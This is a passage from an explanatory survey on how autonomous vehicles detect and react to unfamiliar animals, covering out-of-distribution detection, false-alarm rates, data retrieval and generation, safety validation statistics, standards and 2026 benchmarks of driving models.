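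A car brakes for objects rather than for single points, so another group of researchers works with boxes. Some earlier studies added a small network to an existing detector to sort its boxes into familiar and unfamiliar, and trained it on familiar objects stretched or shrunk to odd sizes. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, dropped that distinction. Their detector has two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", and it takes the car's speed and steering angle as inputs along with lidar and a front camera. During training, an object counted as harmful if enough of its base lay inside a danger zone ahead of the car, whose depth in metres was

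2 × speed in metres per second + a minimum safe distance.

Taha and colleagues trained the detector on known objects in CARLA and tested it on scenes that also contained new kinds of objects. They report that it found the new objects and sorted them by harm. Once a detector has placed a box, simple geometry can determine whether the box lies in the zone. The more useful change is that the network no longer has to match each object to a kind on a list.

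The zone is crude, as they acknowledge by calling it a proof of concept. Its depth grows in proportion to speed, but braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 50 km/h the zone is at least 28 metres deep and the car stops in 21. At 130 km/h the zone is 72 metres deep plus the minimum distance, and the car needs about 111 metres to stop. A moose beside the road also counts as harmless until it steps into the zone.

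### A reasoning layer that runs when the network is unsure

An unfamiliarity score can also trigger a second program. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, again in CARLA. A network combined images from six cameras into an overhead map of the surrounding 100 by 100 metres and labelled each part as vehicle, drivable road, lane marking or everything else. The training data contained no animals.

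The network estimated its model uncertainty in a single run. For each class it computed an amount of evidence, and the uncertainty was

number of classes / total evidence.

With four classes, a total of 40 gives an uncertainty of 0.1, and a total of 5 gives 0.8. When the uncertainty in a frame passed a fixed threshold, the software applied a layer of hand-written rules. The obstacle rules use the behaviour of other traffic. If several vehicles change lane at about the same place and no junction explains it, the layer infers that something is blocking the lane, even if the network has detected nothing there.

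Kimbrell and colleagues tested the network with the rules against a baseline without them, using recordings from two simulated towns in which animals appeared in front of the car.

| Town and system | Accuracy | Precision | Recall (share of animals found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 3, network alone | 93.0% | none reported | 0% |
| Town 3, with rules | 95.0% | 100% | 29% |
| Town 4, network alone | 94.0% | none reported | 0% |
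| Town 4, with rules | 96.0% | 100% | 33% |

The network alone never found an animal, but it was right in at least 93 per cent of frames because most contained none. With the rules, the system found animals in about three in ten of the frames that contained them. These percentages would fit roughly 100 frames per town, with seven animal frames in one town and six in the other, if the rules caught two in each. In that case, the whole improvement would come from four frames.

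Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the misses to the uncertainty estimate, which did not always rise high enough to start the rules. Their table has no row for uncertainty alone, so an alarm based only on uncertainty might have done as well. In a companion test with stopped vehicles as obstacles and the rules always running, the system scored 100 per cent, but every frame contained an obstacle, so false alarms were impossible. The lane-change rule also needs other drivers ahead to learn from, so it would not help a car that meets a moose on an empty road.

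People can read the rules, which is an advantage. When the layer reports an obstacle, it can also output the reason, such as an unexplained lane change by a group of vehicles, whereas an energy value of 4.4 does not include a reason.

### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

The rules raised no false alarms in the animal test, but the test was too small to show that false alarms are rare. If it included about 190 frames without animals, the true rate could still be 1.6 per cent, which at 10 frames a second would mean nearly 600 false alarms an hour.

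Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms. At ten frames a second, it checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces 36 false alarms an hour. Suppose that the car meets an unfamiliar animal once in 1,000 hours and has it in view for four seconds, and that the monitor correctly flags 38 of those 40 frames. Over the same 1,000 hours it raises 36,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 950 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one frame in a million.

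The benchmark figures don't show whether any method achieves this, because they count pixels. LARAD's FPR95 of 0.07 per cent on the obstacle track would mean an average of about 1,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a picture of 1.44 million. Those pixels might form one blob in every picture, causing a false alarm each time, or a large blob in one picture out of a hundred.

Tracking removes some of the false alarms. If they were independent from frame to frame, requiring three in a row would reduce them from 36 an hour to about one every 28,000 hours. But many have a lasting cause, such as a patch of fresh tar or an oddly shaped trailer. Suppose six of the 36 are momentary flickers and the other 30 come from three odd objects, each flagged in ten frames. Tracking removes the six and merges the 30 into three. That leaves three false alarms an hour, or 3,000 for every real animal.

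Tracking cannot detect an animal that never scores above the threshold, and it delays the alarm for one that scores above it only some of the time. If the monitor flags a moose in 60 per cent of frames, independently in each frame, it takes about nine frames on average to flag the moose three times in a row. At 90 km/h the car covers more than 20 metres in that time.

A second sensor can remove some of the remaining alarms. If lidar shows that a patch of tar is flat, for example, the software can drop the alarm. It can also drop alarms about things too far from the road to matter. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes a strange object far from the drivable area as an anomaly that presents no challenge to the car. The cutoff distance has to be larger for animals, because they can move into the road while the car is still braking.

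### What the car can do about an alarm

Ferreira and colleagues found that few studies of monitors examine what happens after the alarm, and that the usual responses are to hand control to a person or to brake hard. They consider a handover hazardous when the car must react quickly, and an emergency stop unsafe in some places, such as a motorway. A third option is to switch to a simpler driving program that does not depend on the network in doubt, but such a program is hard to design because it too must detect what is around the car.

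When only one alarm in hundreds is real, the car's first response has to be one that causes little delay or danger if the alarm is false. Slowing from 90 to 70 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 57 metres to 37, and driving at the lower speed for five seconds delays the passengers by about one second. If it took 950 such slowdowns to prevent one collision with a moose, the total delay would be about a quarter of an hour. The same number of emergency stops in traffic would probably cause more harm than they prevented.

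The car can also widen its safety margin by moving over within its lane, leaving a longer gap to the vehicle in front and planning for the object to move in any direction. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that software that cannot distinguish a car from a truck could fall back on the broader label "vehicle". Similarly, a detector that cannot distinguish a horse from a cow could report "large animal".

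Stopping makes sense when the unfamiliarity score triggers an alarm and other evidence suggests that something solid is in the car's path. The score is then another reason not to trust a label that classifies the object as harmless or a forecast that it will move away.

A driverless car can also ask a remote operator, a person who looks at the camera pictures from a control room and advises the car. This is too slow for an animal that has just stepped onto a fast road, because a car at 90 km/h covers 250 metres in the ten seconds an answer might take. It is also expensive if most alarms are false. If each of 4,000 cars raised three alarms an hour, and each alarm took 30 seconds to check, 100 operators would be busy all the time. Operators are more useful once a car has slowed to walking pace or stopped, when they can recognise a peacock in the lane and tell the car to wait or to creep past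 it.

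## How much can more training examples achieve, and how much would be enough?

The more kinds of animal a car's training data include, the fewer unfamiliar ones it will meet. A company can add examples by searching its existing recordings for animals that nobody labelled, or by generating scenes that no car has recorded. Neither method will cover every animal, so the company also has to decide how much coverage is enough and what to do about the rest.

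### Searching old recordings for a dog

A fleet records far more video than people can label. The video may show hundreds of dogs, but an engineer can't look them up without labels. Text-based retrieval searches unlabeled video using a network, such as CLIP, that was trained on pictures and their captions. The network turns each picture or piece of text into a list of numbers. Training makes a picture's list similar to a text's list when the text describes the picture. To search for dogs, a program converts the word "dog" into numbers and ranks the pictures by how similar their numbers are to the word's.

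In *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?*, Shoeb, Chan and colleagues (2023) built an early version for objects on the road. In their example, a self-driving car has hit a dog, and investigators want to find the fleet's earlier encounters with dogs. The method has five steps.

1. A network trained on Cityscapes scores every pixel for each familiar class, and the program marks the pixels that fit none of them.
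2. A second program removes marked patches that resemble known false alarms in size, position and uncertainty.
3. The program keeps only the patches that lie on the road.
4. A tracker links the patches from frame to frame and drops any object that lasts fewer than ten frames.
5. CLIP compares a cut-out of each object with the query. If one cut-out matches well enough, the program returns the whole sequence.

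Because of the last step, one clear close-up of a dog also retrieves the earlier frames in which the dog looks tiny. Those frames are useful for training because a car has to detect animals while they are still far away.

Shoeb and colleagues tested the method on three small datasets of 20 to 44 videos each. On a scale where 100 means every correct result ranks above every wrong one, it scored 52 and 59 on the two real datasets and 37 on the simulated one. Without the second step, the scores fell to 24, 33 and 36. The method can find only animals that the first network marked as unfamiliar, so it would miss a dog that the network confidently labelled "pedestrian". The third step would also exclude a moose on the verge.

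### SearchAD

In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) tested newer search methods on a much larger collection. They combined 423,798 pictures from 11 public driving datasets, including nuScenes and Cityscapes, and had people look through every one for 90 rare classes of object and scene. This took over 7,000 hours of work across eight months, or more than a minute per picture. Eight of the classes are real animals: cat, cow, deer, dog, donkey, horse, sheep and "wildlife". Moose, bears and peacocks have no class of their own.

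Each method ranks the roughly 79,000 test pictures by how well they match a query. Average precision measures how near the top the correct pictures are. Suppose three pictures show deer and a method ranks them 1st, 10th and 100th. The shares of correct pictures down to those ranks are 1/1, 2/10 and 3/100, so the average precision is the mean of these, 41 per cent.

NARADIO, the best method not trained on SearchAD, averaged 14.3 per cent over all 90 classes and 14.6 per cent over the animal classes. Five of the animal classes are statues, such as stone lions, and without them the animal average is 17 per cent. The table compares NARADIO with GroundingDINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a text query.

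| Animal | NARADIO, average precision | GroundingDINO, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 40.9% | 48.0% |
| Sheep | 29.0% | 10.7% |
| Cow | 28.3% | 16.9% |
| Dog | 28.2% | 29.7% |
| Horse | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| Wildlife | 4.2% | 0.02% |
| Cat | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Donkey | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Some of these classes have very few pictures, so luck may strongly affect individual scores. A mistake that all eight methods made is easier to interpret. When Embacher and colleagues searched for cows, every method's top five results included at least one traffic sign with a cow on it. The methods also vary widely in speed. GroundingDINO needed more than 20 hours for the test set, while BLIP2 could search it in 0.28 seconds once it had converted and indexed the pictures.

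Scores this low would be useless in a moving car, but an engineer searching for pictures can still use them. If half the deer pictures are among the first thousand results, a person spending four seconds on each result will find them in just over an hour. The more serious problem is that the search does much worse on small objects. BLIP2 averaged 13.5 per cent on the largest third of the objects and 1.5 per cent on the smallest third. A search therefore tends to return animals that are close and clear, while a car at 90 km/h has to detect a moose nearly 60 metres away. Training on labelled examples helped somewhat, raising BLIP2's overall average from 9.1 to 12.1 per cent.

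No search can find an animal that the fleet never recorded. More pictures also do not guarantee better detection, as the poor results for dogs in Argoverse 2 suggest.

### Waymo's generated elephant

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a system that generates what its cars' cameras and lidar would record in an invented scene (Waymo, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments and had learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as pictures.

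An engineer can change a scene by writing an instruction, rearranging the road and the traffic, or making the car drive differently. The last option matters for animals because the scene has to respond when the car brakes or steers. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own recordings is limited to what its cars have encountered, and that Genie 3's wider training removes this limit. That is plausible for what an elephant looks like. But the announcement contains only demonstrations, not measurements of whether Waymo's cars drive better as a result. Waymo could train one version of its software with generated animals and one without, then compare them on real recordings of animals that neither version had trained on.

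The recordings would have to be real because Waymo could otherwise repeat the same error in training and testing. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the simulations as a way to train the software on rare situations, and Waymo also presents them as a stricter safety benchmark. If a simulated elephant moves wrongly, software trained on it could pass a test with the same elephant and still fail with a real one.

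### How generated animals may differ from real ones

Shoeb and colleagues preferred real recordings partly because it is uncertain how much of reality generated video covers and how closely it matches. With animals, one likely difference is in gait. An animal's speed is its stride length times its strides per second, so a moose that takes 1.5 two-metre strides each second moves at three metres a second. Suppose a generator gets the legs right but moves the body at only two metres a second. The feet then slide slightly over the road, which a viewer might not notice. A forecasting program trained on such scenes would learn to underestimate the speed that goes with that leg movement. Over four seconds, its forecast for a real moose would be four metres short, more than the width of a lane.

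Fur is harder to get right, because video records visible light and car lidars use infrared. Fur that is dark in visible light can be bright in infrared, so more ordinary video would not show how strongly a bear reflects a laser pulse. Fur also scatters the pulse, and some of the light comes back from below the outer hairs. A generator can learn these effects only from real lidar recordings, and Waymo's presumably contain many dogs but hardly any bears. If the generated bear returns 60 lidar points where a real one would return 20, the car trains on a bear that is easier to detect than a real one.

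A network may also learn to recognise traces left by the generator instead of the animal, just as networks trained on pasted cut-outs can learn to recognise the cut-outs' foreign texture. Mixing real and generated material should reduce this. Waymo says its system can convert ordinary dashcam video into a full simulation, and shows a drive in Norway as an example. If a driver filmed a moose, the animal's appearance and movement would be real, and only the lidar data would be generated.

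### How many species are still missing

A company can estimate how often its cars will meet a species it has never recorded, even without knowing how many species there are. Suppose its log contains 2,000 animal encounters, and 14 species appear in it exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next encounter will be with a new species as

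species seen exactly once / total encounters = 14 / 2,000 = 0.7 per cent.

The reason is that 14 of the 2,000 encounters involve a species that appears nowhere else in the log. Each of those 14 would have been new to a log of the other 1,999. The next encounter is in nearly the same position as any logged encounter, so the chance that its species is new is about 14 in 2,000.

At that rate, a fleet that meets 10,000 animals a year would meet species missing from the original log about 70 times. One recording of a species is also too little to train on. If nine species appear exactly twice in the log, they account for 18 encounters, and removing any one of these would leave its species with a single recording. The chance that the next encounter is with a species recorded only once is therefore about 18 / 2,000, or 0.9 per cent. In total, about 1.6 per cent of encounters would be with species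 recorded once or not at all.

The estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same mix of animals as the log and that they are independent, so a herd of 20 deer has to count as one encounter. The first assumption fails whenever a company moves into a new region. Volvo could have logged 2,000 encounters in Sweden, found hardly any species that appeared only once, and still have been unprepared for kangaroos. Identification errors also affect the estimate, because a moose that the logging software labels "horse" disappears from the count.

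The count of 14 could easily have been 10 or 18 by chance, so the true figure might be between about 0.5 and 0.9 per cent, or somewhat outside that range. The estimate also treats all species alike, although an unfamiliar kind of pigeon is much less dangerous than a moose the system has never seen.

### How many encounters without a failure

The other measure of "enough" is how rarely the car fails. If it fails in 1 per cent of encounters with animals, the chance that it gets through 300 without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A company whose car has done so can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. For other rates, the number of failure-free encounters needed is about three divided by the rate, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three.

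A similar formula gives the distance a car has to drive. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, take it from ISO 21448, an international safety standard:

distance without a failure = −ln(1 − confidence) / highest acceptable failure rate per mile.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails no more often than an acceptable rate, it has to drive without failure for a distance of almost exactly three divided by that rate. If a car encounters one animal per million miles and may fail in 1 per cent of encounters, the acceptable rate is one failure per 100 million miles, so the car has to drive 300 million miles without a failure. Waymo's whole fleet had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026.

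The formula assumes that failures are independent, that no two happen at once, and that the expected number grows in proportion to the distance. The test miles must also resemble the miles the car will drive later. The software must stay the same, because a new version may fail where the old one did not, and this is the hardest condition to meet for a car that changes several times a year. Someone also has to notice every failure. If a car doesn't detect a deer on the verge and the deer stays there, the encounter may count as a success.

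Good systems can fail the test too. A car with a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, one-fifth of the maximum allowed, would get through 300 encounters without a failure only 55 per cent of the time. Betschinske and colleagues point out that a company cannot extend the test after a failure, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass. The company can allow for one failure from the start, but then it needs about 474 encounters instead of 300.

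An average over all animals can also hide failures with unfamiliar ones. Suppose 0.7 per cent of a car's encounters with animals involve an unfamiliar species, and the car fails in all of those and no others. It would still meet the target of a failure rate below 1 per cent.

### Getting there with fewer miles

Nobody has to wait for 300 million miles of ordinary traffic to supply the animals. Betschinske and colleagues describe how to split the risk into two parts:

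failures per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter.

A company can estimate the first part from its recordings and the second from encounters it stages on a test track or in simulation. Each estimate could be wrong, and the chances of error add up. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each estimate needs about 97.5 per cent confidence, which raises the number of staged encounters from 300 to about 370. Staging these on a test track would take a few weeks, rather than years of driving.

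The saving depends on whether the staged encounters are realistic. A dummy moose pulled across a track on a rail may be easier to detect than a live one that steps out of a forest at dusk, and 370 runs with the same dummy provide little evidence about encounters with bears. Generated scenes have the same weakness, as explained above.

Test drivers could also choose routes with more animals. On forest roads with a hundred times as many animals per mile, three million miles would provide the same 300 encounters. Betschinske and colleagues rate this approach poorly because it threatens the validity of the result and too much of the method is still missing. They reviewed ten ways of reducing test driving and concluded that none could fully replace it.

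### How ISO 21448 treats the unknown

Carmakers have long had a standard for parts that break, ISO 26262. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where a camera and a network work as designed and still miss a moose. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by gaps in a system's specification or limits in its performance.

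The standard distinguishes between hazardous scenarios that engineers know about and those they have not discovered yet. The public draft (ISO, 2021) calls these Area 2 and Area 3. For Volvo, kangaroos moved from Area 3 to Area 2 when its engineers took a car to Australia. Once a hazard is known, the company has to reduce the risk by improving the system or restricting how people can use it.

No company can list its unknown hazards, so the standard does not ask for a list of animals. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the aim as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a low enough chance of meeting further unsafe ones. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the standard recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests to gather evidence about unknown scenarios. The company must also keep monitoring its cars after release, partly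 to check whether it estimated the remaining risk correctly.

How low the risk must be depends on the comparison a company chooses. It could require that the car prevent more harm than it causes, or that the remaining risk be no greater than with a competent human driver, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) puts it. For animals, it can be impossible to prove by driving alone that a car meets the human standard. The older American figure of about 200 deaths a year in collisions with wildlife, over roughly three trillion miles of driving, gives one death per 15 billion miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse, a driverless fleet would have to drive 45 billion miles without such a death. Waymo drove 50 million miles in the spring of 2026, and at that rate it would need 225 years.

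A company can instead use more frequent events, such as hard braking or late detection, and estimate how often they lead to injury. The result then depends on that estimate. The standard gives companies a way to make the argument but leaves much of the judgement to them. This is probably unavoidable, but it makes it hard for outsiders to know what "compliant" means when a car encounters a moose.

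### Official tests without animals

Euro NCAP, the European organisation that gives new cars their safety stars, tests whether a car brakes or steers in time to avoid a collision. The July version of its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines five kinds of target: a car, an adult pedestrian, a child, a cyclist and a motorcyclist. None of its scenarios involves an animal. *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2025) also covers only cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists. The "moose test" measures a car's stability as it swerves around traffic cones, not whether its sensors can recognise an animal.

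These are consumer ratings, mostly for cars that people drive themselves, and they do not decide whether a robotaxi gets a permit. But carmakers design for them. A car can do well in both sets of tests without detecting an animal, so the ratings give manufacturers no direct reason to build cars that detect animals.

The closest thing to a pet in the frontal tests is a child-sized dummy that runs out from behind an obstruction. A car that passes has shown that it can react quickly to something small that appears late. Whether it would also react to a dog depends on whether systems trained on one kind of obstacle respond to others. Euro NCAP could test this by adding a dummy animal, ideally a different species each year, and announcing the species only after the cars have been submitted. If manufacturers knew the species in advance, they could train their systems on it, and the test would no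 longer measure how a car responds to something unfamiliar.

### Driving only where coverage is good enough

A company that cannot show that its cars handle moose can reduce the risk without new training data by narrowing the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive. If it keeps its cars off the roads where nine-tenths of their moose encounters happen, moose-related failures per mile fall by about nine-tenths.

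This also makes the staged tests easier. If the car has one encounter per ten million miles instead of one per million, it can fail in 10 per cent of encounters and still stay within one failure per 100 million miles. About 30 staged encounters, instead of 300, are then enough to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A test on public roads would still take 300 million miles, because the acceptable number of failures per mile has not changed.

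*When and How Severely* (2026) measured how much sensor noise an end-to-end driving model could tolerate in six traffic scenarios. A single limit that was safe for all six was needlessly strict for four of them. The paper therefore proposes a separate limit for each scenario, together with a cap on the share of failures that are severe. It did not test animals, but the idea applies to them too. A company could keep its cars off forest roads at dusk but let them drive in a city centre at the same hour. The cap would also distinguish a car that fails with moose from one that fails equally often with peacocks, because failures with moose are more likely to be severe. The paper leaves open how high the cap should be.

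Limiting where and when a self-driving car operates works only for animals whose habits people know. An operator can keep the car out of moose country and off the road around dusk, but it could still meet an escaped peacock or a loose horse. The car also has to recognise when it is about to leave its permitted conditions, for instance because fog is forming.

A speed limit of 30 km/h lets a car stop in about nine metres, with the same reaction time and braking as before, for anything solid it detects, whether or not the training data contained it. A low speed therefore gives better protection than any list of species against hitting an animal that nobody thought to record. However, it is also the limit that passengers are least likely to accept on a country road, where most large animals are.

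## Do driving models react to animals they were never trained on?

Vision-language-action models are end-to-end driving models built on a network that has already learned from general images and text. One hope is that a company may not need recordings of peacocks, for example, if the network has already learned about them. In tests published in 2026, however, such models often registered an obstacle in the car's path and still planned to drive into it.

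### How a model could know a peacock

A vision-language-action model has two main parts. The first, a vision-language model, is trained on a very large number of pictures and their accompanying text. Photographs of peacocks are common on the internet, so this part can link the bird's appearance to the word "peacock" and related words such as "bird". The second part, often called the action head, turns the first part's internal numbers into a planned path for the next few seconds. Engineers train it mainly on recordings of human driving, adjusting it until its path matches the driver's.

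Those recordings rarely show a driver braking hard for something in the lane. Suppose one in 10,000 does, and a model that ignores the obstacle puts the car 20 metres too far ahead in that recording. This adds only two millimetres to the model's average error. In most other recordings, the car's recent speed predicts its speed over the next few seconds well, so a network can do well in training by keeping that speed. The first part may therefore distinguish a peacock from a pheasant even though the second has had almost no training in braking for either.

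### Detectors that accept any word

Engineers can also build general knowledge into the detector. An open-vocabulary detector accepts any word as a label, matches words to regions of the picture much as CLIP does, and draws a box around each match. An engineer can add peacocks by typing "peacock", without new recordings.

Someone still has to think of the word for this type of detector to search for. A broad word such as "animal" would cover species that nobody thought of, but broad words can work badly. In the SearchAD tests, one such detector, GroundingDINO, did much better with "deer" than with "wildlife", though the difference may be partly due to chance.

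Each added word also brings more false detections. If a car checks for 1,000 words, and each wrongly matches something in one frame in 100,000, about 1 per cent of frames will contain a false detection. At ten frames a second, that is about 360 false detections an hour. Some matches will fit the picture but be useless for driving, like the cow signs that turned up in SearchAD's searches for cows.

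Speed is the other limit. GroundingDINO needed at least 0.9 seconds for each picture in the SearchAD tests, and a car at 90 km/h travels about 23 metres in that time. The search covered 90 classes, so a shorter list might take less time, and a company could also use a smaller network or a faster computer.

Some researchers keep the fixed-list detector and add a language model after it. *Unseen Hazard Recognition in Autonomous Driving Using Vision–Language and Sensor-Based Temporal Models* (2026) tested such a system on 200 dashcam videos with hazards outside the usual label lists, including exotic animals. The detector found 72.6 per cent of the rare hazards. A second program, which used 16 frames at a time, found 71.8 per cent. The abstract presents this as an improvement, but it is slightly lower; the program's benefit was steadier results from frame to frame. The detector had been trained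 on COCO, whose labels include bears and birds, so an animal that is exotic on a road may still have been familiar to it.

The language model in this system described each scene using only the detector's labels, boxes and confidence scores, without the picture. It therefore could not report a peacock that the detector had missed, however much it had learned about peacocks.

### Chat models as drivers in 2024

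Sreeram, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Multimodal LLMs as World Models for Driving*, gave six general models short sequences of frames from a car's camera. In one test, an animal or object appeared in a simulated scene, and the model had to decide whether the car could keep moving in its lane. GPT-4V was right in 80 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 73 and Claude 3 in 70. Three smaller models scored between 20 and 27 per cent, worse than random guessing. The results do not separate animals from objects.

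The same models did much worse at choosing what to do. Asked to pick the best of three coloured paths drawn on a picture, none scored above 45 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and with only 20 pictures the difference is two or three correct answers. In another test, a simulated car backed away from a barrier. GPT-4V described the barrier as getting further away, then inferred that the car was moving forward. These models are now well out of date, but the later driving models show a similar gap between registering something and acting on it.

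### Seventeen animals in a simulator

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven models that had learned to drive in the CARLA simulator. It used 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other changes one thing about it. In the animal scenes, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian. Standard CARLA has no animals, so Fail2Drive adds 17, including deer, zebras, pigs and crocodiles.

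Each model gets a driving score, which falls with collisions and other violations, and a success rate, which is the share of routes it completes properly. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two as

combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate).

The drop is relative to the score in familiar scenes, as *BLUE* (2026), another paper that uses these routes, sets out:

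change in per cent = 100 × (changed score − familiar score) / familiar score.

SimLingo's combined score, for example, falls by 23.1 per cent, from 80.9 to 62.2. The last column of the table covers only the category that includes the animals.

| Model | Main input | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes | Change | Changed scenes in the category with animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% | 31.4 (−10.3%) |
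| UniAD | six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% | 26.3 (+4.6%) |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% | 53.0 (−9.6%) |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% | 70.9 (−5.6%) |
| SimLingo | one camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% | 71.1 (−9.0%) |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% | 77.0 (−7.8%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% | 86.6 (−6.2%) |

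The changed scenes were still solvable, since a hand-written program with access to the simulator's exact data scored 94.6 in them, only 1.7 per cent less than in the familiar scenes. General training did not reliably prevent large drops in the learned models' scores. SimLingo and Orion both build on language models, but SimLingo had one of the largest drops. Orion had the smallest, but it started from a much lower score.

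Animals are scored together with altered stop signs and changes to the vehicle ahead, in a category that tests whether a model slows down or stops when the reason for doing so looks unfamiliar. The four best models lost an average of 7.2 per cent in this category. Altered stop signs did not affect three of them, so their drop for animals alone may have been larger.

The detections explain some of the failures. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to animals built somewhat like people, such as deer and zebras. They often mislabelled or ignored low, compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to label long-legged animals "pedestrian" and put the box around their legs. These models apparently braked for an animal when it looked enough like a pedestrian. A moose might look enough like one because of its legs, while a bear on all fours or a peacock with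 its train folded might not.

The animals in these scenes also cross the road, as CARLA's pedestrians do. A moose standing in the lane is closer to another Fail2Drive test, in which the car has to steer around unfamiliar objects that block the way. The four best models scored only between 11 and 23 on that test. In one case the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar points, but the model drew no box around it. When a wall with a picture on it blocked the whole road, the scores of all four models fell from about 100 to zero.

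Models that had learned to avoid one kind of obstacle often relied on a particular cue. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at roadworks with traffic cones but zero when only the large warning sign remained, even though it received the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ scored 33 at ordinary roadworks and zero without the main sign. Neither model had learned a general rule to avoid solid objects.

### Hazards edited into real scenes

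In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted hazards into real pictures, because simulated pictures put models trained on real recordings at a disadvantage. They took 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a public test of driving models, and 1,045 from recordings published by the chip company NVIDIA. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian and a stationary car into each scene, one at a time. Everything outside the object and its shadow stayed the same, so any change in the model's plan came from the object.

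The look-ahead time sets how close the object is. It is 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds, and the object goes where the car's front bumper would be after that time if the car followed its recorded path. At 30 km/h, these times put a standing object about 4, 8, 12.5 and 17 metres ahead. If the car was driving at constant speed, the braking it needs to stop in time is

deceleration = speed / (2 × look-ahead time).

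At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), a car with a two-second look-ahead needs to brake only gently to stop in time, at 2.1 m/s². With a half-second look-ahead, it needs to brake at 8.3 m/s², slightly more than the 8 m/s² that Theodoridis and colleagues take as the limit on a dry road.

Their main measure, P, is the percentage of safe plans. In the NAVSIM scenes, a plan is safe if it causes no collision for which the car is at fault and stays on the drivable area for four seconds. NVIDIA's recordings lack the necessary map, so there only collisions count. To isolate the model's reaction, the researchers have each model plan once from the edited pictures and once from the originals. They then check both plans against the scene with the object in it:

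ΔP = P for plans from the edited pictures − P for plans from the original pictures.

If 2 per cent of the original plans would have missed the object anyway and 30 per cent of the new plans are safe, ΔP is 28 percentage points. A model that ignores the object has a ΔP of zero.

Theodoridis and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models and two world-action models, DriveWAM and SimWAM, which are built on video-generating networks. The table gives ΔP in the NAVSIM scenes at a look-ahead time of two seconds, the easiest.

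| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| SimWAM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models did better with pedestrians in NVIDIA's own recordings, which match the models' usual cameras. But even the best result there was 62 per cent unsafe plans, from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead. In about a third of cases, AutoVLA's plans with and without a crossing pedestrian differed by less than five centimetres on average.

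An ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 per cent of the pictures from the front camera, so the models did not fail because the objects were hard to see. The text that the Alpamayo models generate before planning usually mentioned the inserted pedestrian and included the need to slow or stop, but most of the plans that followed did not include enough braking.

Another test with edited pictures had similar results. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to add hazards to real nuScenes scenes, creating 3,181 test cases. Seven planners entered the hazard area in 78 to 92 per cent of them. These figures are weaker evidence of how the models react, because they include plans that would have entered the area even without the hazard.

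### Why the plan keeps its speed

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of Alpamayo 1.5 to find where it fails to turn what it detects into a reaction. They used pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle stood in the lane. When there was an obstacle, 58.1 per cent of the model's plans drove the car into it. Yet a simple program, given the model's internal numbers for one scene of each kind, could pick out the one with the obstacle 99.8 per cent of the time.

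They then removed the model's inputs one at a time. Removing the record of the car's recent movement changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. The model had evidently learned from the training recordings to keep its speed. It did brake for close obstacles, often almost to a stop, but too late.

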